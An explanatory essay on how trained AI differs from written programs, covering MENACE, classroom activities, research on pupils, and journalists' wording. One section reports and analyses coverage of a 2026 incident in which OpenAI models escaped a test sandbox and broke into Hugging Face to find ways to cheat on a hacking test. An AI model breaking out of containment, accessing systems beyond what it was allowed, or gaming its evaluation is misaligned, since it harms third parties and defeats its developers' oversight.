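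Now suppose the programmers train the network further and it then gives the same position +0.5. The worst result of A becomes +0.5, so the program now plays A instead, even though nobody has edited the search code.

Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s also combined a written search with learned weights, but he and his helpers had defined the terms that the weights applied to, so a person could see what each weight was for. A neural network's internal quantities have no such labels. The written part still guarantees legal play, whatever the network does, if the programmers have coded the rules correctly. The search considers only legal moves, so even a badly trained network can't make the program move a bishop like a knight, though it may make it play very badly.

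## Which demonstrations and classroom activities make the difference visible?

People can agree that AI is "grown, not built" without having seen training change a machine's behaviour. Teachers can show them, and one well-known demonstration doesn't need a computer. In the early 1960s, the British computer scientist Donald Michie built MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), a device made of matchboxes and coloured beads that adjusted its play at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) after every game.

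### A noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes

In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) describes 287 boxes, one for each position the opening player can face, counting rotations and reflections of the board as the same position. Each box has its position drawn on the front and contains coloured beads. Each colour stands for a move to a particular empty square. To find the machine's move, a person takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition catches one bead, and the bead's colour decides the move.

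An empty board offers only three different opening moves (a corner, a side or the centre), because the rest are the same moves on a turned board. The first box holds four beads for each, so each move has a 4 in 12 chance. After the game, the person goes back to every box the machine used and adds three beads of the colour that came out if the machine won, adds one if it drew, or removes the bead that came out if it lost. The table shows how the first box changes when the machine has opened in the centre.

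| Result | Centre beads | All beads in the box | Chance of opening in the centre next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4 | 12 | 33% |
| Win | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| Draw | 5 | 13 | 38% |
| Loss | 3 | 11 | 27% |

Boxes for later turns start with fewer beads: three for each move at the machine's second turn, two at its third and one at its fourth. The same three-bead bonus for a win therefore changes the odds more in later boxes. With three empty squares and one bead for each, a win raises the chance of the chosen move from 1 in 3 to 4 in 6. A loss removes the only bead of that colour, so the machine never makes that move in that position again. Michie wanted this pattern because a late move probably affects the result more than an early one. The method is still crude, since a bad move earns three beads if the opponent then makes a mistake and loses.

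The boxes make the first of the three claims, that behaviour comes from training, unusually easy to see. A class can count the beads before and after 50 games and find that the machine is now more likely to play some moves, though nobody told it which ones were good. People did specify the legal moves when they drew the positions and chose the bead colours.

The machine also makes human choices visible. Michie decided what each result was worth, and for the machine's first tournament he treated a draw as a good result. He later changed a computer version to reward draws when it had mostly been losing and penalise them when it had mostly been winning. A class could reverse the scheme, adding beads for losses and removing them for wins. The same boxes should then gradually lose more often, much as Samuel said his checkers program would if he reversed one sign.

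The opponent also matters, because the games are the machine's training data. Michie notes that learning against random play takes far longer than learning against an expert or a predictable player, who leads the machine through only a small part of the possible games. If only one predictable pupil trains the matchboxes, most of them will still hold their original beads, and the machine will play at random in the positions they represent.

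MENACE is much less useful for demonstrating the second claim, that nobody can simply read off why a system does what it does. Anyone can open a box and see what the machine is likely to do. The beads don't show why the centre is a strong opening, only that games which began there went well, but each box is still labelled with a board position drawn by a person. The billions of weights in a large model have no such labels, and a teacher will have to explain that difference.

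The boxes also look like a filing cabinet, which could reinforce the common belief that chatbots look up stored answers. MENACE is a table with one entry for each position, and it has no move for a position without a box. Michie wrote that his method suits only problems with few enough choices to list one by one. A language model has to respond to sentences that nobody has written before, so pupils also need to see a system handle something new.

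### Writing the rules first

In one common exercise, pupils write rules for a task, watch the rules fail, and then train a system to do the same task. The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), a framework for schools, suggests a version in which pupils sort pictures of rubbish. They first consider why random sorting would be unreliable. Then they give specific criteria to a classmate who plays a robot, and watch what the classmate does with new pictures that don't match them. Finally, they explore how a system could sort better using patterns in collected data, such as a class survey.

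Suppose the pupils' rule sends anything clear and bottle-shaped to recycling, and everything else to the bin. It works until the teacher holds up a flattened bottle, a milk carton and a glass vase. The pupils patch the rule, and the teacher finds another exception. After a few rounds they have met one of the main reasons for using training at all. For many practical problems, according to Tedre, Toivonen and colleagues (2021), in *Teaching Machine Learning in K–12 Computing Education*, collecting enough data is much easier than working out the rules. ("K–12" means from kindergarten to the end of secondary school.)

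The survey is the weak part of the low-tech version, because if pupils read the results and then decide what the robot should do, they have only written another rule. They need to watch examples being turned into behaviour by something other than a person.

Teachers often show the difference with Google's Teachable Machine, which runs in a web browser and requires no programming. Pupils create two categories, "recycle" and "bin", photograph several objects for each with the computer's camera, and press a button to train the model. When they hold up a new object, the tool displays a percentage for each category. If they swap the labels and train the model again, it sorts the other way round, although nobody has changed the software.

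Trained models also fail differently from the written rule, because they have no faulty line to find and correct. The photographs include the wall behind the objects, so a model that works at one desk may do badly at another. Tedre and colleagues report that children discovered this when they tried their mood-recognition system in a new place. Another group trained an app to tell boys' voices from girls', but it was unreliable because primary school boys and girls sound much alike.

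Teachable Machine can learn from a few dozen photographs because it starts with a network already trained on many other images. The pupils train only the last part. Unless the teacher mentions this, the pupils may greatly underestimate how many examples such a system needs.

There is a good argument for having pupils try to write rules before they train a model. Many people assume that programmers wrote a system's behaviour, and pupils who have just failed to write it themselves have a reason to doubt that. But the evidence for this order is indirect. Schwartz and Bransford's experiments support studying contrasting cases before hearing the principle, which a teacher can arrange with either activity first, as long as the explanation comes last. The trials described below did not compare the two orders.

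A class that only sees rules fail may also conclude that training is always better. The OECD and European Union guard against this by asking older or more advanced pupils to compare calculators, traffic lights and thermostats, which follow set rules, with image recognition and translation, and to consider why each approach suits its task. A teacher could make the same point by asking pupils to sort numbered cards into odd and even. One short rule sorts every card correctly, while a model trained on photographs of the cards might misread a number that wasn't in its training data.

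### How much of the process pupils need to see

In an exercise like this, pupils both supply the examples and test the result. In *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?*, Hitron, Orlev and colleagues (2019) studied whether pupils need to do both. The study involved 30 children aged 10 to 13, none of whom said they were familiar with AI or machine learning. Each child used a hand-held stick with a motion sensor, which sent its movements to gesture-recognition software on a laptop.

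One group recorded and labelled gestures, tested the trained system with new gestures, and could then add more examples. A second group recorded and labelled gestures but got no feedback. A third group only tested a system that the researchers had already trained.

The tasks were to make the system recognise stillness, then a circle, then both a circle and a square. The software put every movement into one of its existing categories, so if the only category was "circle", it labelled any movement a circle. The children had to work out that it also needed examples of things that were not circles.

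Before and after the activity, the researchers asked each child how a system that recognises tennis strokes works. They also asked about an everyday case, either a self-driving car that detects obstacles or a smart speaker that recognises family members' voices. For each answer, they noted which of three needs the child mentioned: many examples, varied examples, and examples of what the thing is not. The table shows the total number of mentions. The group that did both activities had ten children, so its highest possible total was 30.

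| Group | Tennis, before | Tennis, after | Everyday case, before | Everyday case, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled and tested | 1 | 16 | 3 | 14 |
| Labelled only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tested only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the children who both labelled and tested improved. They did nearly as well on the everyday case as on the tennis one, which is encouraging because the everyday case was about a system that the activity did not include. But some of what they had learned did not carry over. All ten mentioned all three ideas when they described their own activity, yet only three mentioned the need for counterexamples in the tennis case, and three in the everyday one.

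Hitron and colleagues conclude that seeing only half of the process led to "no learning at all". The groups were small for such a strong conclusion, though the difference between them is hard to dismiss. The children who did both activities also got more practice, which may explain some of their advantage. Some of the children came from a coding event, and no group skipped the activity altogether. The researchers could also give scripted hints to children who were stuck, and one of these, "The device knows only what you trained it to know", comes close to giving the answer.

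A less obvious weakness of the scoring is that a child could do well on all three ideas and still think that a trained system keeps its examples and looks through them. Before the activity, one child said that a self-driving car has huge databases of photos that somebody put in, and compares what it sees with them. Hitron and colleagues counted this as an accurate explanation. It recognises that the system depends on examples, but it also expresses the filing-cabinet belief. The children's own device may have encouraged this belief, since its software worked by comparing sequences of movements.

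Other designers have tried to make the training examples, or what the machine has learned from them, easier to inspect. Gestures disappear once they are made, and *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* notes that children can find them hard to examine and compare. Its 14 participants, aged 7 to 13, trained image classifiers instead and tested each other's models. In *Zhorai*, Lin, Van Brummelen and colleagues (2020) had 14 children aged 8 to 11 train a conversational agent by talking to it, and report that diagrams of the agent's knowledge helped make that knowledge understandable. Both studies are too small to show which design teaches best.

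### Training a small language model

A gesture recogniser has little obvious connection with a chatbot. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had students train a language model instead. (This is Nicolas Pope, a computing researcher in Finland, not the Pope who criticised the evolution analogy.) Their tool, the Little Language Machine, runs in a web browser and offers models with a few million parameters. The user chooses a text, such as children's stories or the works of Shakespeare, and starts the training. The model produces random characters at first, but its output becomes more coherent within minutes.

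The study took place in a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university, before the course had covered machine learning. Students first wrote how and why they thought language models sometimes produce text that is wrong, implausible or nonsensical. For homework, they chose data, trained models, watched the output change and described what they saw. Then they answered the same questions again. 162 students completed every stage and agreed to take part in the research.

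The share of students who blamed wrong output on the training data rose from 13 per cent to 38 per cent. They cited problems such as too little data, poor-quality data, bias or too short a training period. Mentions of two mistaken explanations, that the model had failed to search the web or had mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

Pope and Tedre describe no control group. Every student did the homework, so some of the change may have come from answering the questions twice or talking to classmates. Students who had just chosen training data for homework could also have guessed that "training data" was the answer their teachers wanted. The change is large enough to justify a comparison with a control group, especially as the activity is short and works on cheap laptops.

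The teachers hoped students would come to blame the training data, but after the homework 62 per cent still did not. Some continued to blame the user's prompt or the model's randomness, and others said the model "hallucinates", which names the problem without explaining it. Pope and Tedre say these answers were often closer than before to how language models work, but accept that the activity did not give students a complete picture.

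It is also unclear how much better the new answer is. A tiny model writes nonsense largely because it is small and has seen little text, and students watched the nonsense decrease as training went on. If they apply this to a commercial chatbot, they may conclude that it invents a court case because it had too little training data or because the data contained the false case. The data can matter, but even a model trained only on true statements can produce a false one. The rise to 38 per cent doesn't include answers based on next-word prediction, which would belong in a separate category for how the model works.

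A teacher could address this by training the same sort of tool on text made up entirely of true sentences about which city is in which country. A partly trained model may well put Rome in France, although no sentence in the text does. Pupils who searched the text for the mistake would not find it, so they would have to explain it by the way the model combines patterns. This is much closer to what happens with the invented court case.

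### Following the steps without learning the mechanism

Tedre and colleagues reviewed 63 publications about teaching machine learning in schools and listed the main pitfalls. One is that pupils learn the workflow (collect examples, label them, train, test) but not the mechanism. A pupil can complete every step in Teachable Machine without knowing what happens after they press the training button. This has no simple fix, because a tool that beginners can use immediately has to hide most of the calculation, and following all of it takes statistics that young children have not learned.

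MENACE avoids part of the problem because each adjustment is a bead that a child can pick up, and the mathematics is counting and fractions. But playing enough games takes patience, and the result can only play noughts and crosses. The two demonstrations work well together because the beads show an automatic adjustment that Teachable Machine hides, while Teachable Machine can handle objects it has not seen. Tedre and colleagues mention secondary school students who went further and programmed a simple object recogniser themselves, using only a few features of each image.

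Pupils may also see the machine as a person. Tedre and colleagues link this partly to the machine's workings being hidden, particularly with younger children, and warn of the "Eliza effect", in which a system seems much smarter than its inner workings justify. The activities may add to the problem by casting the child as a teacher. Some children in the studies Tedre and colleagues reviewed felt that they and the machine could teach each other. One child in the gesture study said that the device "learned from me", and the researchers also said in their hints that the child had "taught" it.

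Michie put "punished" and "rewarded" in quotation marks when he described his matchboxes. Chalkdust's *Menace*, a popular account of the machine, keeps the quotation marks but adds that the process is much like the way a child learns. The matchboxes make this comparison easy to correct, because the whole reward is three beads that somebody drops into a box. Pupils who have dropped the beads in themselves have seen a reward that nothing wants or enjoys, unlike a dog's treat.

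Tedre and colleagues warn of these pitfalls from experience and do not measure how often they occur. They describe most of the research as conceptual or exploratory, including reports of the type "I went there and I saw this". Their review appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, when school projects mostly involved images, sounds and movement.

### A different kind of reasoning from programming lessons

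Pupils who have taken programming lessons may find training harder to accept in one respect. Tedre and colleagues argue that such lessons present computing as a series of exact steps that a person can trace. Pupils learn to fix a program by following what each line does until they find the mistake, and to expect a correct program to give the right result every time. They gradually form a mental model of what the computer does when it runs their code, which computing teachers call a *notional machine*.

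With a trained rubbish sorter, by contrast, no line of code is responsible if a crushed can goes to the wrong place. Pupils might add photographs of crushed cans, train the model again and see whether it improves. They also need to retest the objects it sorted correctly before, because the new training may have changed those results too. Even then, they can only say how often the model is right. Tedre and colleagues describe this as a shift from correctness to effectiveness, and from tracing steps to trial and error. Pupils think less about the procedure and more about which examples will produce the behaviour they want.

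The difference is easy to exaggerate, because a neural network also runs in exact steps. Karpathy's small language model is 200 lines of ordinary code, and a child can carry out MENACE's entire procedure by hand. But the steps explain less in a large network, where someone could confirm that every multiplication is correct and still not know why the network classified a can as a banana.

Tedre and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what this means for teaching. In their abstract, they say teachers must abandon the belief that rule-based programming is central to the next generation of computing education. In the body, they write that machine learning is "an addition, not a replacement", because real applications nearly always combine the two. Chatbots and chess engines support the second position, since they use both.

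### What school curricula ask for

School guidelines now include the difference between designed and learned systems, though usually as one item among many. AI4K12, a working group on teaching AI from kindergarten to high school, built its guidance around five "big ideas". In Tedre and colleagues' list, these are that computers perceive the world through sensors, reason about it through models, learn from examples, interact with people, and affect society. The difference belongs mainly to the idea that computers learn from examples.

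The OECD and the European Commission released a draft of their own framework in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft, according to Rowe's (2026) announcement, also called *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. The final version sets out 19 competences in four areas (engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it), each with basic, intermediate and advanced levels.

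One of the framework's competences covers this difference. At the basic level, pupils should recognise that people program some AI systems with specific rules, while others learn patterns from data. The rubbish-sorting exercise illustrates this competence. At the advanced level, pupils argue for a rule-based approach, a trained one or no AI at all in cases such as route planning and content moderation. Like the EU's AI Act, the framework counts some rule-based systems as AI. This allows a fair comparison, but it means pupils can't use "AI" to mean only systems that learn.

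Classroom materials give a lot of attention to the choices people make when building AI systems. The OECD and European Union want pupils to see these systems as "deliberate and human-driven, rather than inevitable". In one activity, pupils decide what data they would collect to train a recycling sorter. In another, they vote for a class pet, compare the result with surveys of their year group and of the whole school, and consider how an AI system's recommendation might change with its training data.

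The framework gives less attention to how hard it is to find out why a system produced a particular output. This comes up at the advanced level, where pupils consider transparency when they choose an approach, or weigh a climate model's predictive power against its reduced transparency. None of the 19 competences is specifically about this difficulty. A pupil could therefore do well on the framework's other demands and still assume that a chatbot's developers can look up why it gave a particular answer.

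Another competence concerns the words pupils use. Beginners discuss why phrases such as "AI thinks" are misleading, and advanced pupils practise explaining AI tools in terms of what the framework calls "programmed processes" rather than human qualities. That wording helps correct the idea of a humanlike mind, but it could easily bring back the idea that programmers wrote the behaviour. A teacher could avoid both misconceptions by asking pupils which parts of the tool people programmed and which parts training produced.

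## How do journalists explain it?

A teacher can spend a whole lesson explaining a trained system with matchboxes and beads, but a news reporter usually has one sentence for background, and many readers will stop soon after it. An editor who spoke to none of the people involved often writes the headline. The people who know most about a new AI system also tend to be selling it. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, quotes the AI researcher Abeba Birhane as saying that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said".

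Reporters leave things out because of these limits. But a short sentence of background can mislead, and a better one doesn't have to be longer.

### Background sentences from 2024 to 2026

One of the better examples is TIME's *Chris Olah* (2024), a short profile of the Anthropic co-founder who spoke of growing neural networks. It explains that readers who looked inside a network trained to recognise cats would find only "lots of very complicated numbers being multiplied together" and "no section of code" for telling a whisker from a tail. Because the profile has just mentioned algorithms that learn patterns from data, readers can gather that the ability came from training and that nobody can tell how it works just by reading the numbers. It also describes how Olah's team found groups of neurons that match particular concepts, so readers are less likely to conclude, as Twyman did, that no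 one understands anything.

The passage is weakest on the third claim, about human choice, because it leaves out the people who collect the cat pictures and decide what the network is for. TIME discloses that Anthropic's investors include Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns the magazine.

In the Fox News story *Majority of Americans don't trust AI-generated election information, poll finds*, Nerozzi (2024) wrote as background that AI programs "can only sort, remix and regurgitate information scraped from somewhere else" and can't think or reason like a human. A reader who accepts this will stop believing that AI has a humanlike mind and believe instead that it gives stored answers, which was already the most common wrong belief in the Searchlight poll.

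A more accurate sentence would have fit in the space Nerozzi used. Nerozzi's full sentence has 30 words, and this one has 23: "Chatbots generate likely text using patterns learned from material their developers collected, so they can produce false statements that appear nowhere in it."

In April 2025 Quanta Magazine ran the headline "AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK", which corrects one misconception but doesn't describe what AI is like instead.

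In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, a commentary on the website Tech Policy Press, Ball (2026) explains why chatbots sound like people. He attributes this partly to "deliberate product design", because many users prefer a friendly system, and partly to training, because people wrote most of the text that models learn from. He overstates the case when he says models "simply cannot help but" imitate their data, since post-training can change a model's style a great deal. But the commentary was long enough for him to mention both training and the developers' choices.

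Two Indian newspapers defined AI agents for their readers in July 2026, after agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps without a person approving each one. The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI's AI agents go 'rogue'?* (2026) says that agents "typically operate within preset boundaries". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI models escape Sandbox, hack Hugging Face during security test* defines them as systems that "complete tasks on their own after receiving instructions from humans". Neither definition tells readers that an agent may do something nobody specified. The phrase "preset boundaries" also fails to distinguish the limits of a test environment, which are ordinary software, from a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which comes from training.

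The ratings below are a judgement on the quoted passages and their immediate context, not on the whole articles.

| Source | Date | Behaviour came from training | Nobody can simply read off why | People chose data, objective and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nerozzi | September 2024 | No | No | Partly ("scraped") |
| Quanta Magazine, headline | April 2025 | No | No | No |
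| Ball | March 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Indian Express | July 2026 | No | No | Partly ("preset") |
| Hindustan Times | July 2026 | No | No | Partly ("instructions") |

A reporter can also spoil a good quotation by explaining it. The Daily Dot quotes Olah as saying "We don't program AI, we grow it", and adds that he was "emphasizing the autonomous nature of AI training". Olah's "we" refers to people, but the reporter's explanation leaves them out.

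### Five explanations of one break-in

The July 2026 incident was harder for journalists to explain. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could attack vulnerable software. It had loosened their usual safeguards and placed them in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. After OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, reporters and their sources variously attributed the behaviour to a bug, a badly built test, an order, a choice by the models, or training.

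The bug was in the software around the models. Hindustan Times' *The machine that picked its own lock* reports that the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, a New York Times report that other papers reprinted, quotes a Berkeley professor who thought OpenAI had not built an adequate sandbox. (The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.) These flaws explain how the models got out but not why they tried, since a payroll program could run in the same sandbox for years without trying to get out.

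Others said the models had followed orders. Toohey (2026), in *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out* on Boing Boing, wrote that OpenAI "dares them to break into things" and that the models "took it too literally". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who said of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." But nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, and a system that took its instructions literally would have kept to the software it was given. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says in the same article that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

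Hawkins (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System*, explained the attack as the agent's choice, writing that it "took it upon itself" to attack. Hindustan Times similarly wrote that the models "picked the target themselves". That is a fair description, since no person picked Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why a model would pick such a target. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's AI agent went 'rogue' and hacked another company* quotes an executive at a security company who attributes the choice to "natural instinct", but a model's tendencies come from training rather than being inborn, as instincts are.

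*What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), an Associated Press explainer published in The Korea Times, quotes two experts with contrasting views on whether the AI acted on its own. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to that idea. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, and the system had "followed specific instructions". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the agent had done the hack "all by itself" and "sort of thought to itself" about who would have the answers.

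Each of them was partly right, since people did switch off the safeguards and nobody directed the agent to its target. But their accounts leave readers with a machine that either obeyed or made up its mind, and both ideas are close to mistaken beliefs that people already hold. Shea-Blymyer's other comparison was better. In it, someone tells a student to do bad things, locks the student in a room and goes away for the weekend. The student still has a mind, but the comparison at least includes the person who gave the order.

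The clearest reference to training in these reports came from Hindustan Times. Relaying a Bloomberg story with an unnamed source, it said that three models were involved and that OpenAI had deliberately trained one of them without "some of the usual corrective techniques". This account is third-hand, concerns the training of only one model, and doesn't explain what the rest of that training had encouraged. Still, it connects the behaviour with training and with a decision that people made. Stokel-Walker's article, which considers the word "rogue" more carefully than most, never mentions training.

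Reporters had few details. Neither company replied to Stokel-Walker straight away, and one of his sources asked OpenAI to publish more so that other researchers could work out what had happened. But a reporter could have given the basic explanation without those details: "Nobody programmed the models to attack Hugging Face. They learned in training to keep pursuing a goal, in ways their developers can't simply look up, and OpenAI chose to relax their safeguards."

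### Headlines about "rogue" AI

Hobbhahn accepted the word "rogue" if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals, and a headline is too short to explain which meaning is intended.

The Los Angeles Times ran an early Associated Press report under the headline *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and hacked a rival* (O'Brien, 2026), but none of the company statements quoted in it contains the word "rogue". Newsday ran the later explainer under the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (Associated Press, 2026), although Cools says in the text that the AI didn't go rogue in that sense. Stokel-Walker's article quotes Woodward as saying "It's not gone rogue", yet its browser page title includes "OpenAI's rogue agent".

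The headline of Booth (2026), *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, is just as dramatic about the same event but still names the company. OpenAI is its subject, so someone who reads only the headline at least knows who was supposed to be in control.

### When reporters quote the chatbot

Ball describes how a misunderstanding of how chatbots work led to false news. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of women and girls. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received the stock reply "legacy media lies". Its journalists then apparently took a post by Grok as a fuller statement from the company. The post expressed regret for "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

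A user asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and it generated one. Newsweek then reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC reported that Grok was fixing the lapses. The Guardian reported that xAI said it was improving its systems, though the company had made no such statement. Reuters later amended its story.

Grok could not investigate what went wrong. It produced text that resembled a company's apology, which was no better as evidence than Claude's account of how it adds numbers. No reporter would quote a payroll program on the causes of a payroll error, but a chatbot looks like a source because it answers in sentences.

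### Studies of news coverage

A handful of articles can't show how common any of these explanations are. According to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026), Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and two colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries for mental verbs such as "learns", "means" and "knows" used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". They were surprised to find that such pairs were infrequent.

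That is some evidence against the complaint that reporters constantly describe AI as a mind. But the search covered only those two terms, so it would have missed "the agent thought" and "the models picked". Its results were also published before the coverage of the break-in. "Learns" is hard to count because it attributes a human ability to a machine but is also the shortest way to tell readers that nobody programmed the behaviour.

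The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read the news more closely but on a much smaller scale. They examined over 50 stories from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, according to their blog, AI Snake Oil. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) illustrates each recurring fault with an example but does not count how many stories had it.

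Neither study measures how often journalists tell readers whether a system follows written rules or learned from examples. Fitzgerald's review of the term "neural network" came closer, but it covered law journals.

### Advice for reporters

Much of the checklist is advice against making AI seem human by describing it as acting on its own, comparing it to a brain or illustrating a story about financial software with a robot. Another item, on not hiding the human labour behind a system, supports the third claim.

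A New York Times article about schools described a designed system as a learned one, which is the reverse of the usual mistake. It reported that an automatic grader "teaches itself how to score", but Kapoor and Narayanan found that the grader only compared pupils' answers with correct ones that people had entered.

The last item on the list conflicts with the second claim. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a "category error" to describe AI tools as inscrutable black boxes, because this lets developers escape responsibility for their choices. They argue that the law on credit scoring, for example, concerns how a system treats people, which outsiders can examine without knowing how it works inside. This is a good point about credit scoring, since an auditor can compare which applicants get loans without reading the model's weights. But examining decisions would not have told OpenAI why its models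 looked for a way out of the sandbox. A reporter can respect both points by writing that developers can't directly read a system's reasons, so they are responsible for testing it properly before they use it.

The checklist also dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. Its first item warns against describing AI as acting without human supervision. Applied strictly, that warning would rule out an accurate report of the break-in, since the agent took thousands of actions that no person approved.

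Many newsrooms follow the Associated Press stylebook, which first gave guidance on covering AI in August 2023, when Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* announced ten new terms. The entries reproduced in Associated Press' *AI*, which predate the 2026 edition, contain versions of all three claims, but in different places: machine learning works "without being explicitly programmed", some complex algorithms are "not always fully understood by their creators", and people with their own "biases and aims" build the systems. A reporter who looks up only "ChatGPT" will find a correct account of word prediction, but also a mention of "a large database" of books and online writing, which could easily suggest that the answers are stored.

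The May 2026 edition of the AP Stylebook added an entry on AI agents. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the entry describes agents as designed to act autonomously on someone's behalf and advises reporters to explain what a particular agent is for. In September, the stylebook's editors posted that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, they also told reporters to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Those four questions cover human choice fairly well, but they don't cover how the system came to behave as it does.

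*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects objections to the September post from staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their employers have an interest in how people see AI, but the argument made by Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at DeepMind, doesn't depend on who employs him. He noted that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and that people routinely use such words without meaning them literally. Experiments on readers can help settle whether the words mislead. Either way, a reporter could follow the stylebook by writing that "the system accessed Hugging Face's servers" and still tell readers nothing about training.

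Even critics of humanlike wording find it hard to avoid. Columbia Journalism Review columnist Anika Collier Navaroli mocks the phrase "going rogue" by comparing OpenAI's agent to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. The relative, she writes, was just a child with good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". Applied to the agent, that description implies that it wants things, which the Associated Press had told reporters not to imply.

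*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) advises against such comparisons altogether, though it admits that technical descriptions mean little to the average user. The follow-up, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), recommends describing what people build and use a system to do, and treating the people, not the system, as the ones who act. It acknowledges that the results can be clunky and longer, which is a problem for someone who has only one sentence. The advice also works less well for learned systems than for designed ones. A reporter who followed it strictly might write that OpenAI used its models to break into Hugging Face, and readers would reasonably conclude that somebody at the company had ordered the attack.

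## Do wording and metaphor change what people think?

Bender and Inie advise writers to avoid humanlike wording because they think it makes people trust and rely on AI systems too much. Researchers have now run several experiments to test this. Most measure attitudes, such as trust, fear or support for regulation, but an explainer mainly wants to give listeners a correct mental model.

People's attitudes toward AI and their understanding of it can change separately. A politician can come to fear AI without learning anything about how it is trained, and people who wrongly picture a chatbot as a library may trust or distrust it. So even if two texts produce the same level of trust, readers may have understood one much better than the other.

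### The same articles in two kinds of wording

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared humanlike and plain wording. Americans with no background in computer science answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, which choose what a shop or video site shows each user. Each set of articles had a humanlike version and a plain one.

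To make the plain version, the researchers replaced verbs that suggest human activity and described AI as a tool that people use. For example, "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". Both groups read that nobody fully understands how language models work, but the humanlike articles described this as "how they think and make the decisions they do" and the plain ones as "the mechanisms behind them".

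A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, to check whether one reading session could change people's answers at all. If it couldn't, finding no difference between the two wordings would be only weak evidence that wording has no effect.

The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, the value of safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society. Hou and colleagues drew 13 outcomes from them and analysed 815 people's answers. For each outcome they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the wording matters and that it doesn't. A factor of 1 favours neither, and they count anything above 3 as at least moderate evidence.

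With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no difference" on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between about 4 and 9. It was inconclusive on whether AI will become as good as human teachers. For the articles on language models alone, the evidence was weaker: it favoured no difference on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six.

The table shows the average change, on five-point scales, for the two outcomes on which the articles about danger had a clear effect.

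| Articles | View of AI's effect on society | Confidence in safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Dangers of AI | −0.40 | −0.32 |

The safety testing questions asked before the reading differed from those asked after it, so the changes in that column are useful only for comparing the groups. On both outcomes, the wording changed answers by less than a tenth of a point, much less than differences in the articles' content did.

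These two outcomes are the best evidence that wording has little immediate effect. On the other 11, even the articles about danger produced no clear change. Perhaps nothing people could read in one session would have changed those answers, so the similar results for the two wordings are weaker evidence.

Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation, to see whether they would pick up humanlike wording. Those who had read the humanlike articles on language models used no more of it than those who had read the plain ones. The articles about danger did seem to increase participants' use of humanlike wording. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.67, which they treat as inconclusive elsewhere.

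The participants were all Americans from an online panel, and they read the articles only once. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects might build up over years of reading the news. They also cite two earlier experiments in which wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products. Bender and Inie both worked on one of them.

The experiment did not measure how well participants understood the articles. Hou and colleagues asked nine multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence the author had used to illustrate letter frequencies, but these tested memory and attention and served to exclude careless readers. For the articles on language models, they excluded 38 of the 200 people who got the plain version and 25 of the 200 who got the humanlike one. The plain version may have been harder to follow, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

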